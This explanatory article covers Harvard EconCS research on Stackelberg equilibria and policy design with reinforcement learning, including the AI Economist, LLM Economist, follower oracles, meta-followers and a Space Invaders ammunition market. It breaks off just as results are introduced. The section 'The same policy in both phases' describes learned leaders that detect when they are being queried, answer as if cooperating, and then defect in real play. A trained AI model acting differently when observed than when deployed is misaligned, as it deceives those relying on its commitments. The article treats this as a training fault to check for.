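# Harvard EconCS research on Stackelberg equilibria and policy design with deep reinforcement learning

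## Leaders, followers and the AI Economist

When a tax authority sets tax rates, people change how much they work and when they take their income. Sellers in an online marketplace likewise change their prices in response to its fees and search rankings. In both cases a designer chooses rules and other people adapt to them, so rules that look good given people's current behaviour can fail once that behaviour changes. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that data gathered under old rules are a poor guide to how people will act under new ones.

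Since about 2020, several groups of computer scientists have tried to get around the difficulty with simulations. They fill a model economy with agents that learn, let a program propose rules, and adjust the rules according to how the agents respond. One line of this work comes from Harvard's EconCS (economics and computer science) group, particularly David Parkes, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Gianluca Brero and their co-authors. It combines reinforcement learning, a method of machine learning, with the Stackelberg equilibrium, an idea from game theory.

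### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed, and may involve chance. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the estimates used to choose actions.

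In Q-learning, the program stores an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), for every situation *s* and action *a*, of the total reward that will follow if it takes *a* now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards the reward it has just received plus the highest estimate available in the next situation. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run some episodes, then shift the policy's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, is a policy-gradient method designed to limit how far one batch of experience can move the policy.

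Neither approach is especially dependable. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns that the algorithms are brittle, need a lot of data and are sensitive to small changes in their settings. They are also not guaranteed to find the best overall policy, except in problems small enough to store as a table.

Designers rarely see everything that matters. A tax authority sees what people earn but not how talented they are, and a marketplace operator sees prices but not sellers' costs. The standard model of one agent in that position is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and the agent observes only part of the state. A Markov game extends the model to several agents over many steps. At each step every agent acts, the next state depends on the current state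 and their joint action, and each agent receives its own observation and reward. A strategy in such a game is a policy covering every situation, so committing to a strategy means committing in advance to how to act in all of them.

### Moving first

Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching while the other stays put. The definition treats the players alike. A Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described the situation in 1934, does not. One player, the leader, commits to a policy. The other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds as well as it can. The leader therefore picks the policy that earns it the most once it has counted in the response:

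$$\pi_L^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_L} \; r_L\big(\pi_L, \mathrm{BR}(\pi_L)\big)$$

Here $\pi_L$ is the leader's policy, $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_L)$ is the follower's best response to it, and $r_L$ is what the leader then expects to earn.

*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) illustrates the difference with an old game called the Battle of the Sexes. Ann and Ben want to have dinner together. Ann prefers restaurant A and Ben prefers restaurant B, but both would rather eat together at either restaurant than eat alone. Each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Ben's.

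| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If neither player randomises, there are two Nash equilibria: both go to A, or both go to B. Nash equilibrium alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. If Ann leads and commits to A, Ben gets 1 by joining her and 0 by eating alone, so he joins her and she gets 2. She would get only 1 by committing to B. The only Stackelberg equilibrium is dinner at A when Ann leads and dinner at B when Ben leads.

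Ann's commitment must be firm, because she loses her advantage if Ben thinks she will give way at the last minute. In a game with many steps, the leader commits to a rule, which can include threats and promises. Gerstgrasser and Parkes mention the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. If the leader commits to tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), the follower's best response is to cooperate.

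A tax authority or a marketplace fits the leader's role because it publishes rules and is then affected by how people respond to them. It usually has many followers, and its rules create a further game among them, which may have several equilibria. A full statement of the designer's problem therefore also has to specify which response the followers settle on.

In opponent shaping, a neighbouring line of research, agents also account for how others learn. Its best-known methods are LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, and M-FOS, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022. Gerstgrasser and Parkes explain that these methods deliberately let the other agents learn only "a little bit" between the shaping agent's own updates, because the goal is to predict and exploit how they learn. The goal of Stackelberg methods is to find a policy that still does well after the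 others have adapted as much as they like. That goal seems right to me for a tax schedule that will stay in force for years, though an agent that meets a rival for a few rounds might reasonably prefer opponent shaping.

### The AI Economist

The AI Economist was the first prominent attempt to design taxes this way. Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott, Sunil Srinivasa, Parkes, Richard Socher and two colleagues, most of them at Salesforce Research, released a first preprint in April 2020. A second followed in August 2021, and *Science Advances* published the work in May 2022.

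The main simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, is a small two-dimensional world with four or ten workers. They move about, collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses for income. Workers differ in skill, so the same action earns some of them more than others, and every action costs labour. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. A worker with money *C* and accumulated labour *L* has utility

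$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L, \qquad \eta > 0,$$

so each extra coin is worth less than the one before, while each unit of labour costs the same. The worker's reward at each step is the change in this number.

The planner is also a learning agent. At the start of each tax year, it sets a marginal rate for each of a fixed set of income brackets. All workers face the same schedule, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among them. The planner can observe trades but not skills. According to *Large Legislative Models* (2024), a later study of AI policymaking in simulated economies, the planner's network has a separate output for each bracket, each output picks from a list of possible rates, and the program uses the outputs only when a tax year begins. The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) define in two ways in *The AI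 Economist*. One is an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with low pre-tax incomes. The other is equality multiplied by productivity.

Training both levels at once is hard because a change in tax rates changes what the workers should do, and when the workers adapt, what the planner has learned about which rates work goes out of date. *The AI Economist* (2021) therefore divides training into two phases. In the first, the workers learn without taxes, and the penalty for labour rises gradually. Untrained workers act more or less at random, so if the penalty were high from the start, they would learn that doing nothing is safest. In the second phase, the planner joins in and the ceiling on tax rates rises slowly. An extra term in the objective, entropy regularization, rewards agents for keeping some randomness in their policies, so that workers encounter many different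 tax schedules before the planner settles on one. Even so, the planner's reward swung widely early in training across the ten runs that Zheng and colleagues plotted.

They first tested the method where the answer was known. In an economy with a single step, the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best marginal rate at income *z*:

$$T'(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e}$$

*G*(*z*) is the weight society puts on an extra coin for people earning above *z*, *a*(*z*) describes how quickly incomes thin out above that point, and the elasticity *e* measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep. With *G* = 0.5, *a* = 2 and *e* = 0.25, the formula gives a tax rate of 50%. Doubling *e* to 0.5 lowers the rate to 33%. The AI Economist recovered the Saez optimum in the one-step economy without being given the formula. This is decent evidence that two-level learning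 can work, although it covers only the easy case.

The dynamic economy has no known optimum, so Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with baselines, including a tax schedule from the Saez formula. On one map with four workers, the learned schedules raised weighted utility by 8% and the product of equality and productivity by 12% over the Saez baseline. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%, according to the 2021 preprint. Zheng and colleagues say the learned schedules did better because the Saez formula assumes a static economy, while workers in this one trade with one another and specialize as builders or traders.

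In the first preprint, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) had reported a larger improvement in the trade-off between equality and productivity, 16% among simulated workers. The schedules that produced it had a higher top rate and larger net subsidies for low incomes than the baselines. They also tested a learned schedule on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid according to their performance. With these participants, the trade-off was about the same as under the Saez schedule, and only income-weighted welfare was higher.

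The workers also learned to game the tax by choosing when to earn. Zheng and colleagues distinguish this from evasion, since workers in the simulation cannot hide income. Suppose a schedule takes 40% of the first 50 coins in a year and 10% of anything above that. A worker who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 40 in total, while one who earns 100 in one year and nothing in the next pays 25. Nobody programmed this behaviour, and one-period tax theory cannot account for it because it covers only a single year. The learned schedules still beat the baselines.

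Zheng and colleagues write that the framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its agents adapt along with the taxes. I think that is right about the simulated workers, but the critique was originally about the gap between modelled and real behaviour, and a simulation with four learning agents still has that gap. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that nobody should apply the conclusions from Gather-Trade-Build to the real world. The planner and the workers also learn at the same time, and Gerstgrasser and Parkes later pointed out that such a process need not end in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

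### Taxes set by language models

Other researchers took up the idea. Rawat treats the AI Economist as the main reference point for research on two-level policy design and describes a larger-scale successor by Mi and colleagues from 2024. Work on learned taxation continued in 2026 with *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of the Stackelberg idea than the AI Economist's other successors, and it replaces the specially trained networks with a language model. It explicitly describes taxation as a Stackelberg game between a planner and up to 100 workers, all played by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Each worker has a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data and a written persona, such as a startup founder who regards high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers choose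 their weekly hours, from 0 to 100, and the planner can move each bracket's rate by up to 20 points a year. Instead of retraining the model's weights, the program puts past results into the prompt, including the best tax schedule found so far, and the model uses them to choose its next move.

In this design, the planner changes the tax rates only after a "tax year" that gives the workers time to adjust. Karten and colleagues measured how long that year has to be. The planner reached 62.3% of the best attainable welfare with 8 steps per year, 84.9% with 64 and 90.0% with 128. Increasing the year to 256 steps brought no further gain, which is consistent with the workers' utilities having stopped changing after about 120 steps. The runs with short years were also much shorter overall, but they gave the planner roughly as many chances to revise the rates, so the time to adapt looks like the better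 explanation. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that a planner will choose worse rules if it judges them before the workers have adapted.

The abstract of *LLM Economist* describes improving welfare relative to Saez solutions, but the paper's results show the opposite. In the test with the seven US federal brackets, the language-model planner raised welfare by 93% over actual US rates, while a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler test with three brackets. However, these Saez schedules had an advantage, because Karten and colleagues computed them by varying the rates around a solution the planner had already found. The 93% gain also depends heavily on the welfare measure, which divides each worker's utility by income, and on a language model's judgement of how satisfied workers are with their taxes.

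Karten and colleagues then let the workers vote each year on who should be planner. In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with each new tax schedule. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' skills are fixed, that they used only one small model, and that the personas reproduce the census only one trait at a time.

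### The Harvard papers

Parkes links the AI Economist to the Harvard papers, which address the same two-level problem and examine when a learning method can be trusted to solve it. The series began with auctions. In *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms* (2021), Brero, Alon Eden, Gerstgrasser, Parkes and Duncan Rheingans-Yoo trained a program to sell goods by approaching buyers one after another with take-it-or-leave-it prices. The buyers had no reason to behave strategically, so the program did not have to account for them adapting their behavior.

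That changed later the same year with a workshop paper, *Learning Stackelberg Equilibria in Sequential Price Mechanisms*, in which Brero, Darshan Chakrabarti and colleagues let buyers send messages before the selling starts. How buyers use the messages depends on what the seller does with them, which makes the designer a Stackelberg leader. Chakrabarti and Vincent Li joined the group for this paper, which contains the first version of the group's central method, writing the leader's problem as a learning task for a single agent. In 2022 Brero, Eric Mibuari, Nicolas Lepore and Parkes applied the approach to online platforms whose sellers use pricing algorithms.

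Gerstgrasser and Parkes published *Oracles & Followers* in June 2023 and presented it at the ICML machine-learning conference. *Oracles & Followers* gave the earlier methods a common framework and proved when they work. That December, they also presented it at a workshop on multi-agent security and AI safety. The paper acknowledges a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people. The foundation lists a $140,000 grant to them for "Designing Robust Cooperative AI Systems", a project on leaders whose commitments promote cooperation among others. It dates the grant to 2024, although the paper acknowledged it in 2023.

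The most recent paper, *Stackelberg POMDP* by Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, appeared on October 7, 2026. It combines the 2021 workshop paper, the 2022 platform study and the 2023 framework, and adds new theory and experiments. Gerstgrasser, Brero and Eden share the main credit, and Amy Greenwald of Brown University is a co-author. Most of the group has left Harvard. Gerstgrasser is at OpenAI, Brero at Bryant University and Eden at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, while Parkes remains at Harvard. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for part of the work, and the Swiss National Science Foundation supported Brero.

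## How the leader's problem becomes a single learning task

A designer with several followers has to specify which response they settle on. The same can be true with only one follower, because it may be indifferent between two responses. A small game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a study of how game theory and reinforcement learning correspond, shows how much a tie can affect the leader's payoff. One of the leader's actions gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader plays that action and earns 2. Suppose it instead commits to playing that action with probability *p*. If *p* is below 1/2, the follower chooses the response that is better for the leader, who earns 3 + *p*. If *p* is above 1/2, the follower switches and the leader earns 1 + *p*. At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader earns 3.5 or 1.5 depending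 on how the follower breaks the tie.

### Follower oracles and query oracles

Gerstgrasser and Parkes deal with this by making the response part of the problem's definition. A follower oracle is a mapping from each leader policy to the followers' response, and whatever it returns counts as the response, ties and all. It may choose at random, so the leader's objective is an average:

$$\pi_L^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_L} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_F \sim \mathcal{B}(\cdot \mid \pi_L)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_L(s_t, a_{L,t}, a_{F,t})\right]$$

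Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the oracle and $\pi_F$ are the followers' policies, which stay fixed during the game's *T* steps. At step *t* the state is $s_t$, the leader and followers take actions $a_{L,t}$ and $a_{F,t}$, and the leader earns $r_L$. The expectation also covers chance events during play.

The 2023 framework required the oracle to return an equilibrium among the followers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2026. Their oracle can return any behaviour, including the high prices that some pricing algorithms learn to sustain, and they call the solution a "behavioral Stackelberg equilibrium".

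In practice the oracle has to be an algorithm that can get information about the leader's policy. A query oracle does this only by specifying a situation the leader might face and receiving the action the leader would take there. If the policy is randomized, each query returns a new random draw. A follower that learns by playing against the leader is a query oracle because it only receives the leader's actions, and so is a meta-follower, which makes a short, fixed list of queries. An algorithm that calculates a best response from the weights of the leader's neural network is not a query oracle.

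The queries also let the followers observe the policy the leader has committed to. This matters because, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, a player is a leader only if the follower can observe its policy.

### One training episode

The prisoner's dilemma makes a convenient example. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
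|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Suppose the leader and follower play five rounds and each remembers only the other's last move. Each player then chooses between two actions in three situations: in the opening round, after the other cooperates, and after the other defects. This gives eight deterministic policies. The simplest query oracle that Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe works by trial and error, so the follower would try all eight policies against the leader and keep the one that earned it the most.

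That takes 40 queries, five for each candidate, which make up the response phase. At every step the leader receives an observation as it would in the game and answers with an action, but it earns no reward. In the reward phase that follows, a new game starts, the follower keeps the policy it chose, and the leader plays five rounds and collects its payoffs.

The program that trains the leader treats all 45 steps as one episode of a single-agent task called the Stackelberg POMDP. The hidden state includes the follower's record of which candidates it has tried and how they scored.

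The construction turns the leader's problem into the kind that reinforcement learning assumes. If followers adapt outside the episode, the leader's environment changes even when the leader has done nothing, which a POMDP does not allow. When they adapt within the episode, every change in their behaviour follows from the hidden state and an answer the leader gave.

### What the theorems say

Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved the result in two steps in 2023. Lemma 1 shows that if a learning problem computes the followers' best response to each leader policy and scores the policy against that response, then an optimal solution, together with the followers' response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The lemma nearly restates the definition, but it applies to every kind of leader algorithm and is useful as a checklist. Theorem 1 adds that the leader's problem can be written as a POMDP if the oracle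 is a query oracle. The proof lists what the state must contain (the oracle's internal state, the game's state and the followers' memory) and checks that nothing else affects the next step.

The 2026 version, Theorem 5.1, is sharper. It concerns memoryless policies, whose action depends only on the current observation. Each observation in the Stackelberg POMDP contains the leader's whole history in the game so far, so the leader can still remember what a follower did three rounds ago, but not earlier queries. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that memoryless policies match the leader's possible commitments one for one, with equal expected return, so the best memoryless policy is also the best commitment.

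The proof starts from the fact that a memoryless policy gives the same distribution of actions in a given situation whether the situation arises in a query or in play. The response phase therefore runs the oracle on the policy the leader will use in play, and ends with a response drawn from $\mathcal{B}(\cdot \mid \pi_L)$. The reward phase is a fresh game against that response. Since the response phase gives no reward, the expected return of the episode equals the leader's objective.

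The theorem does not guarantee that deep reinforcement learning will find the best policy. In 2023 Gerstgrasser and Parkes wrote that such algorithms "can be expected to converge under standard assumptions" on a POMDP, which is optimistic for neural networks and long stretches without reward. The 2026 paper claims the guarantee only for the formulation and tests the training empirically. Gerstgrasser and colleagues train the leader with PPO and a centralized critic, a second network that estimates future reward. The critic can use the followers' internal state during training, but the leader's policy never receives it. Some other methods have convergence proofs but need stronger assumptions. One that Vinzenz Thoma and colleagues published in 2024 provably reaches a point where small changes no longer help, if the problem is smooth and the program can take derivatives of the model.

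The theorem also does not guarantee that the followers' response is an equilibrium, or even a good response. If the oracle trains followers with ten episodes of Q-learning, for example, the leader's optimum is the best commitment against followers trained that way.

### Credit for answering queries

Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that learning can fail if the leader's training data omits the steps of the response phase, even though the leader receives no reward in them. Their Theorem 2 uses a prisoner's dilemma with the leader's two rows of payoffs swapped.

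| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader now does better by cooperating, while the follower is still tempted to defect. Tit-for-tat remains the leader's best commitment because the threat of answering defection with defection keeps the follower cooperating. The leader then gets 0 in every round, the highest payoff the game offers.

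Now suppose the follower switches to its best response as soon as the leader's policy changes. If the leader plays tit-for-tat, the follower always cooperates, so the leader never sees a defection and learns nothing about how to respond to one. If the leader responds to the follower's last move in any other way, the follower always defects. The leader then receives −2 when it cooperates after a defection and −3 when it defects, so all its experience of defections counts against retaliating. Both tabular Q-learning and basic policy-gradient learning eventually abandon the threat to retaliate, whatever the learning rate.

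A response phase fixes this because the oracle must query the leader at least once about its action after a defection. When the leader responds "defect", a whole game of cooperation follows, and the learning algorithm attributes the reward to that response. In the experiments, leaders trained without the queries failed across learning rates and algorithms, but evolutionary search still succeeded. It makes random changes to the whole policy and keeps the direction that raises total reward, so it doesn't need to attribute the reward to particular actions.

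In 2026, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replace Theorem 2 with an analysis of REINFORCE, the textbook policy-gradient method, which multiplies the episode's reward by a score for each action the policy sampled. The true gradient is the sum of two averages, one from the actions in the game and one from the answers to queries. Training on the game alone is unbiased only if the query average is zero.

In the example, the leader picks *a* and the follower picks *b*, each either 0 or 1. The leader earns 2*b* − *a*, and the follower earns 1 if it matches the leader. The leader plays 1 with probability *p*. The follower queries the leader's policy once, receives a randomly drawn action *X*, and plays *b* = *X*. The leader then draws a fresh action *A* for the game, so its reward is 2*X* − *A*. Its expected reward is 2*p* − *p* = *p*, so the true gradient is 1 and the leader should raise *p*.

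The REINFORCE score for a draw *Y* is (*Y* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Because *X* and *A* are independent, the score for *A* responds only to the −*A* in the reward, and the score for *X* only to the 2*X*:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[(2X-A)\,\frac{A-p}{p(1-p)}\right]}_{\text{game: } -1} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[(2X-A)\,\frac{X-p}{p(1-p)}\right]}_{\text{query: } +2} \;=\; 1$$

A leader trained only on the game learns that playing 1 lowers its reward, but not that its answer to the query affects the follower's choice, so its policy moves in the wrong direction. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the leader with and without credit for the query, starting from *p* = 1/2, with 25 runs of 1,000 updates each. The leader's expected reward ended at 0.989 with credit and 0.011 without it.

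The same game shows how much the best commitment depends on the oracle. A follower that knew *p* exactly would play 1 whenever *p* was above 1/2, so the leader could earn almost 1.5 by setting *p* just above 1/2. Against a follower that asks only once, the leader can earn at most 1, by always playing 1.

Theorem 2 shows that two standard algorithms fail in one game if the follower responds at once. The 2026 result gives the size of the error in any finite game, but only for one algorithm, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues say outright that it does not show every method needs to keep the queries. Besides evolutionary search, some methods use calculus to account for the follower's response. LOLA, for example, differentiates through one step of the follower's learning, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains. Unlike a query oracle, this requires a model of how the follower learns.

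Keeping the queries makes episodes long, since a learning follower may repeat the same query thousands of times. If the leader commits to a policy without randomness, the program can store its first answer to each query and reuse it in both phases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to drawing the whole policy before the episode begins. However, the leader can no longer mix its actions. In the game where mixing earns the leader 3.5, it can earn at most 3 without mixing.

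### The same policy in both phases

A leader that can tell queries from real play can easily cheat by answering the queries as if it were going to reciprocate and then defecting in real play.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in the five-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, using a meta-follower that asked the leader what it would do in each of the three situations. The leaders that also received a signal telling them which phase they were in all finished with a payoff of 0 per round, which means that they defected throughout while the follower cooperated. The leaders without the signal all finished at −0.8 per round, which is what a leader gets by defecting in the opening round and reciprocating afterwards (0 once and −1 four times). This is slightly better than ordinary tit-for-tat, which earns −1 per round, because a follower that tried to punish the opening defection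 would only hurt itself.

The leader cannot earn the higher score of 0 by committing to a single policy that the follower knows. It earned that score because the follower responded to one policy and the leader played another. A programmer could easily introduce this fault by accident. Gerstgrasser and Parkes note that a step counter in the leader's observations is enough to reveal the phase, and that a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, could learn to count steps without one. An unexpectedly good training score is therefore a reason to check what the leader can observe.

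### Reward only after adaptation

The remaining condition concerns when the leader receives its reward. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested it on an altered Battle of the Sexes. The leader's payoffs are as before, but the follower now gets only 0.001 at restaurant A, against 2 at B. If the leader commits to A, the follower's best response is still to join it there, but the follower learns this slowly because the reward is so small. The follower had ten episodes of Q-learning to adapt before the final game.

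When only the final game counted, all 25 runs reached the leader's best payoff of 2. When the leader also collected its payoffs during the ten learning episodes, only 5 of 25 runs did, and the other 20 ended at B. In a second version, the leader lost 5 whenever it and the follower went to different restaurants. All 25 runs still reached 2 when only the final game counted, but none did when payoffs from the learning episodes were included. The leader had good reason to choose B, since the ten learning episodes contribute far more to its total reward than the one final game and the follower learns to go to B quickly.

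Gerstgrasser and Parkes found a related problem in the Battle of the Sexes. Both players could get stuck at the follower's favourite restaurant if the follower kept what it had learned, instead of restarting, each time the leader's policy changed. Keeping it should save time, since a small change in the leader's policy should need only a small adjustment. The 2026 definition of a query oracle rules out the problem by requiring a fresh start for every response.

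### What this means for earlier methods

Gerstgrasser and Parkes used Lemma 1 to judge two earlier systems, and concluded that neither is guaranteed to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The AI Economist updates its planner before the workers have finished adapting. According to *The AI Economist*, each round of training updates the workers' network 40 times and the planner's 4 times, and the workers continue from where they left off. The planner also seems to collect reward while the workers are still learning. However, the workers can see the current tax rates, and early in training they face highly random ones, so they may have a reasonable response ready when the planner tries a new schedule. Gerstgrasser and Parkes see this as a rudimentary form of the meta-follower. The lack of a guarantee does not show that the learned taxes were bad, but nobody can tell from the training procedure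 alone how far they are from the best commitment.

The other system comes from DeepMind's *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), which trained a "mechanism" to steer participants who learn. Participants start from random policies and improve step by step against a fixed mechanism, for 50 steps in simple two-player games. The program then adjusts the mechanism to raise its total return over all of those steps. The participants start afresh each time, but the leader earns reward while they adapt, which is the fault that led most runs to the wrong restaurant. Gerstgrasser and Parkes say the method would fit their framework if it counted only the return at the end.

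However, Balaguer and colleagues deliberately rewarded the mechanism while participants were still learning, because they wanted it to do well throughout that process. They tested it on groups of four people, who played a ten-round investment game in which each person put part of an endowment into a common pool, the pool grew by 60%, and the mechanism decided how to share it out. Across 236 groups, the learned mechanism produced higher welfare than the standard sharing rules they compared it with, although they had to discard 39% of the responses because participants dropped out. People are still learning for much of a ten-round game, so a mechanism that sacrificed those rounds for a later equilibrium would have served them badly.

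Both Harvard papers acknowledge this and describe reward during adaptation as a valid aim when the leader cares about the transition. The right objective depends largely on how long the rules will last compared with how long people need to adjust. If adjustment takes ten rounds and the rules stay in force for a thousand, the transition is about 1% of the total and a designer can nearly ignore it. In the restaurant experiment, the transition took up ten of the eleven plays. A tax reform probably falls in between, since a government may keep the schedule for decades but still has to get through the first few years.

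## Followers trained in advance across many leader policies

Training a leader this way is slow because the followers have to adapt from scratch to every policy the leader tries. In the five-round prisoner's dilemma, the follower's search takes 40 of the 45 steps in each episode, even though the follower has only eight policies to choose from. A follower learning a video game may need millions of steps, and the leader may need thousands of episodes.

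Letting the follower keep what it has learned would save time, but Gerstgrasser and Parkes found that play in the Battle of the Sexes can then get stuck at B, the follower's favourite restaurant.

For example, suppose the leader and follower have been meeting at B, so the follower values B at 2. It has never met the leader at A, so it values A at 0. Now the leader switches to A. Each time the follower goes to B and finds nobody there, it lowers its estimate for B by a fifth. After ten such visits the estimate is still about 0.21. One exploratory visit to A, where the follower earns 1, raises the estimate for A only to 0.2, so the follower still prefers B. If the leader judges its new policy at this point, it earns nothing and switches back. A follower that starts afresh has no earlier estimates to correct.

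Keeping the follower's learning also lets the leader's environment change between episodes, which the single-agent construction was meant to prevent.

### Learning to respond to any leader

Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead train the follower once, before the leader's training starts. Different leader policies give the follower different games, but its actions and observations are the same in all of them, so what it learns against one leader can help against another. The procedure has four steps:

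1. Draw a random leader policy and ask what it would do in each situation on a fixed list. The answers are the context.
2. Let the follower play an episode against that policy, with the context attached to everything it observes, and update it by ordinary reinforcement learning. Repeat with a new random leader each time.
3. Freeze the follower, which is now the meta-follower.
4. Train the real leader. Each episode opens with the same questions, which earn the leader nothing, and continues with the game itself, in which the meta-follower sees the leader's answers.

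The meta-follower learns nothing new in the last step. Its behaviour changes from one leader policy to the next only because the context changes.

In the prisoner's dilemma with one-step memory, it is enough to ask the leader how it acts in the first round, after the other player has just cooperated, and after the other player has just defected. The three answers form eight contexts, one for each deterministic leader policy. Tit-for-tat, for example, gives the context "cooperate, cooperate, defect", and a well-trained meta-follower responds by cooperating. The response phase shrinks from 40 steps to 3, and the whole episode from 45 to 8.

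The theorem on query oracles applies to meta-followers but does not guarantee that they respond well, which depends on their training in advance. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues could check the responses to every leader policy. They trained each meta-follower until its total payoff over five rounds was within 0.25 of the best possible against all eight policies.

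Most policies are harder to describe. A leader that remembers all of the follower's moves in a ten-round game can face 1,023 different situations, even if it never randomises. If it does randomise, each answer to a query is a single draw, so a leader that cooperates 60% of the time will often look as if it always cooperates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues accept that a short list of queries cannot identify an arbitrary policy, but they argue that in areas such as pricing and resource allocation, the leader's answers in a few key situations reveal enough of what it intends.

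The meta-follower cannot account for what the leader would do in unlisted situations, so a leader trained to maximise reward may learn to behave well in the listed situations and exploit the follower in the others. This would still be an optimal commitment under the theorem, although a follower that could examine the whole policy would respond differently. For games where nobody can write a suitable list, Gerstgrasser and Parkes point to recurrent networks that infer the context during play.

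### Twelve repeated games

Gerstgrasser and Parkes first tested the method on 12 symmetric games with two players and two actions each, including the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken. Each episode was ten rounds of one game. Both players remembered both moves from the previous round, so there were five situations to ask about: the opening round and the four possible combinations of previous moves.

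With PPO training the leader, the method reached or came very close to the best possible reward in every game. It took about 50,000 environment steps, including those used to train the meta-follower. The comparison method, which Brero and colleagues used in 2022, also trains the leader with PPO but makes the follower relearn by Q-learning for each leader policy. It needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still well short of the optimum after two million. Gerstgrasser and Parkes ran and tuned both methods themselves, so the reduction in steps of at least tenfold is credible for games of this size.

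Gerstgrasser and Parkes also compared their results with *The Good Shepherd*, where Balaguer and colleagues trained a leader by evolutionary search and reported its final performance at 1.28 billion steps. Balaguer and colleagues published no learning curves, so their method may have converged much earlier, and dividing 1.28 billion by the meta-follower method's 50,000 steps does not give a measured speed-up. Their other version differentiates through the follower's learning. Gerstgrasser and Parkes estimate that it needs the equivalent of at least five million steps, but any comparison is rough because it works from a description of the game instead of samples. The evolutionary version and the meta-follower method reached about the same final rewards.

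These games suit the new method well because they have so few contexts. Five questions with two possible answers each give only 32, so random leaders soon cover them all and the meta-follower never has to respond to one it hasn't seen. The benchmark is good evidence that training in advance saves time, but it hardly tests whether a meta-follower can generalise.

At the end of each experiment, Gerstgrasser and Parkes froze the leader and trained the follower for another 50 iterations against that leader alone. Any improvement would mean that the follower's earlier response was not the best one. The follower improved only in the experiments they had designed to fail. This test checks whether the follower responds well to the policy the leader chose, which is half of what a Stackelberg equilibrium requires. It cannot show whether the leader rejected a better policy because the meta-follower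 responded badly to it.

### Trading ammunition in Space Invaders

For a harder test, Gerstgrasser and Parkes turned *Space Invaders*, an arcade game about shooting descending aliens, into a market for ammunition. Neither player starts with any bullets. The seller receives up to five, one at a time at random moments, and can either fire each bullet or offer it to the buyer. The seller gets a reward of 0.1 for each alien it hits and the buyer gets 1, so both can gain from a sale.

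How the buyer and seller split the gains from trade depends on who leads. A seller that commits to its prices can charge just under what a bullet is worth to the buyer. A buyer that commits to a maximum price can pay just over what the bullet is worth to the seller. The 2023 version allowed only the prices 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Because some shots miss, a bullet is worth slightly less than 1 to the buyer and slightly less than 0.1 to the seller, so the best price is 0.75 for a leading seller and 0.25 for a leading buyer. The program learned the optimal behaviour in both cases.

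Gerstgrasser and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in 2026 with continuous prices from 0 to 1. The seller and the buyer play separate copies of the game for 200 decisions each, and play pauses five times for a trade. The seller names a price and the buyer names a threshold, the most it will pay. If the price is no higher than the threshold, the buyer gets the bullet at the seller's price. The context consists of the leader's five prices or five thresholds. It leaves out how the leader shoots, which does not affect the follower because only the trades connect the two copies. The experiment therefore avoids the problem of policies that a few queries cannot describe.

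The method can save a lot of computation. Training each meta-follower took about two million steps, and each leader then trained for about 9,500 episodes. Repeating the follower's training in every episode would have taken about 19 billion steps. The queries added only five steps to an episode of 205.

The results below are averages over 25 leader runs per role.

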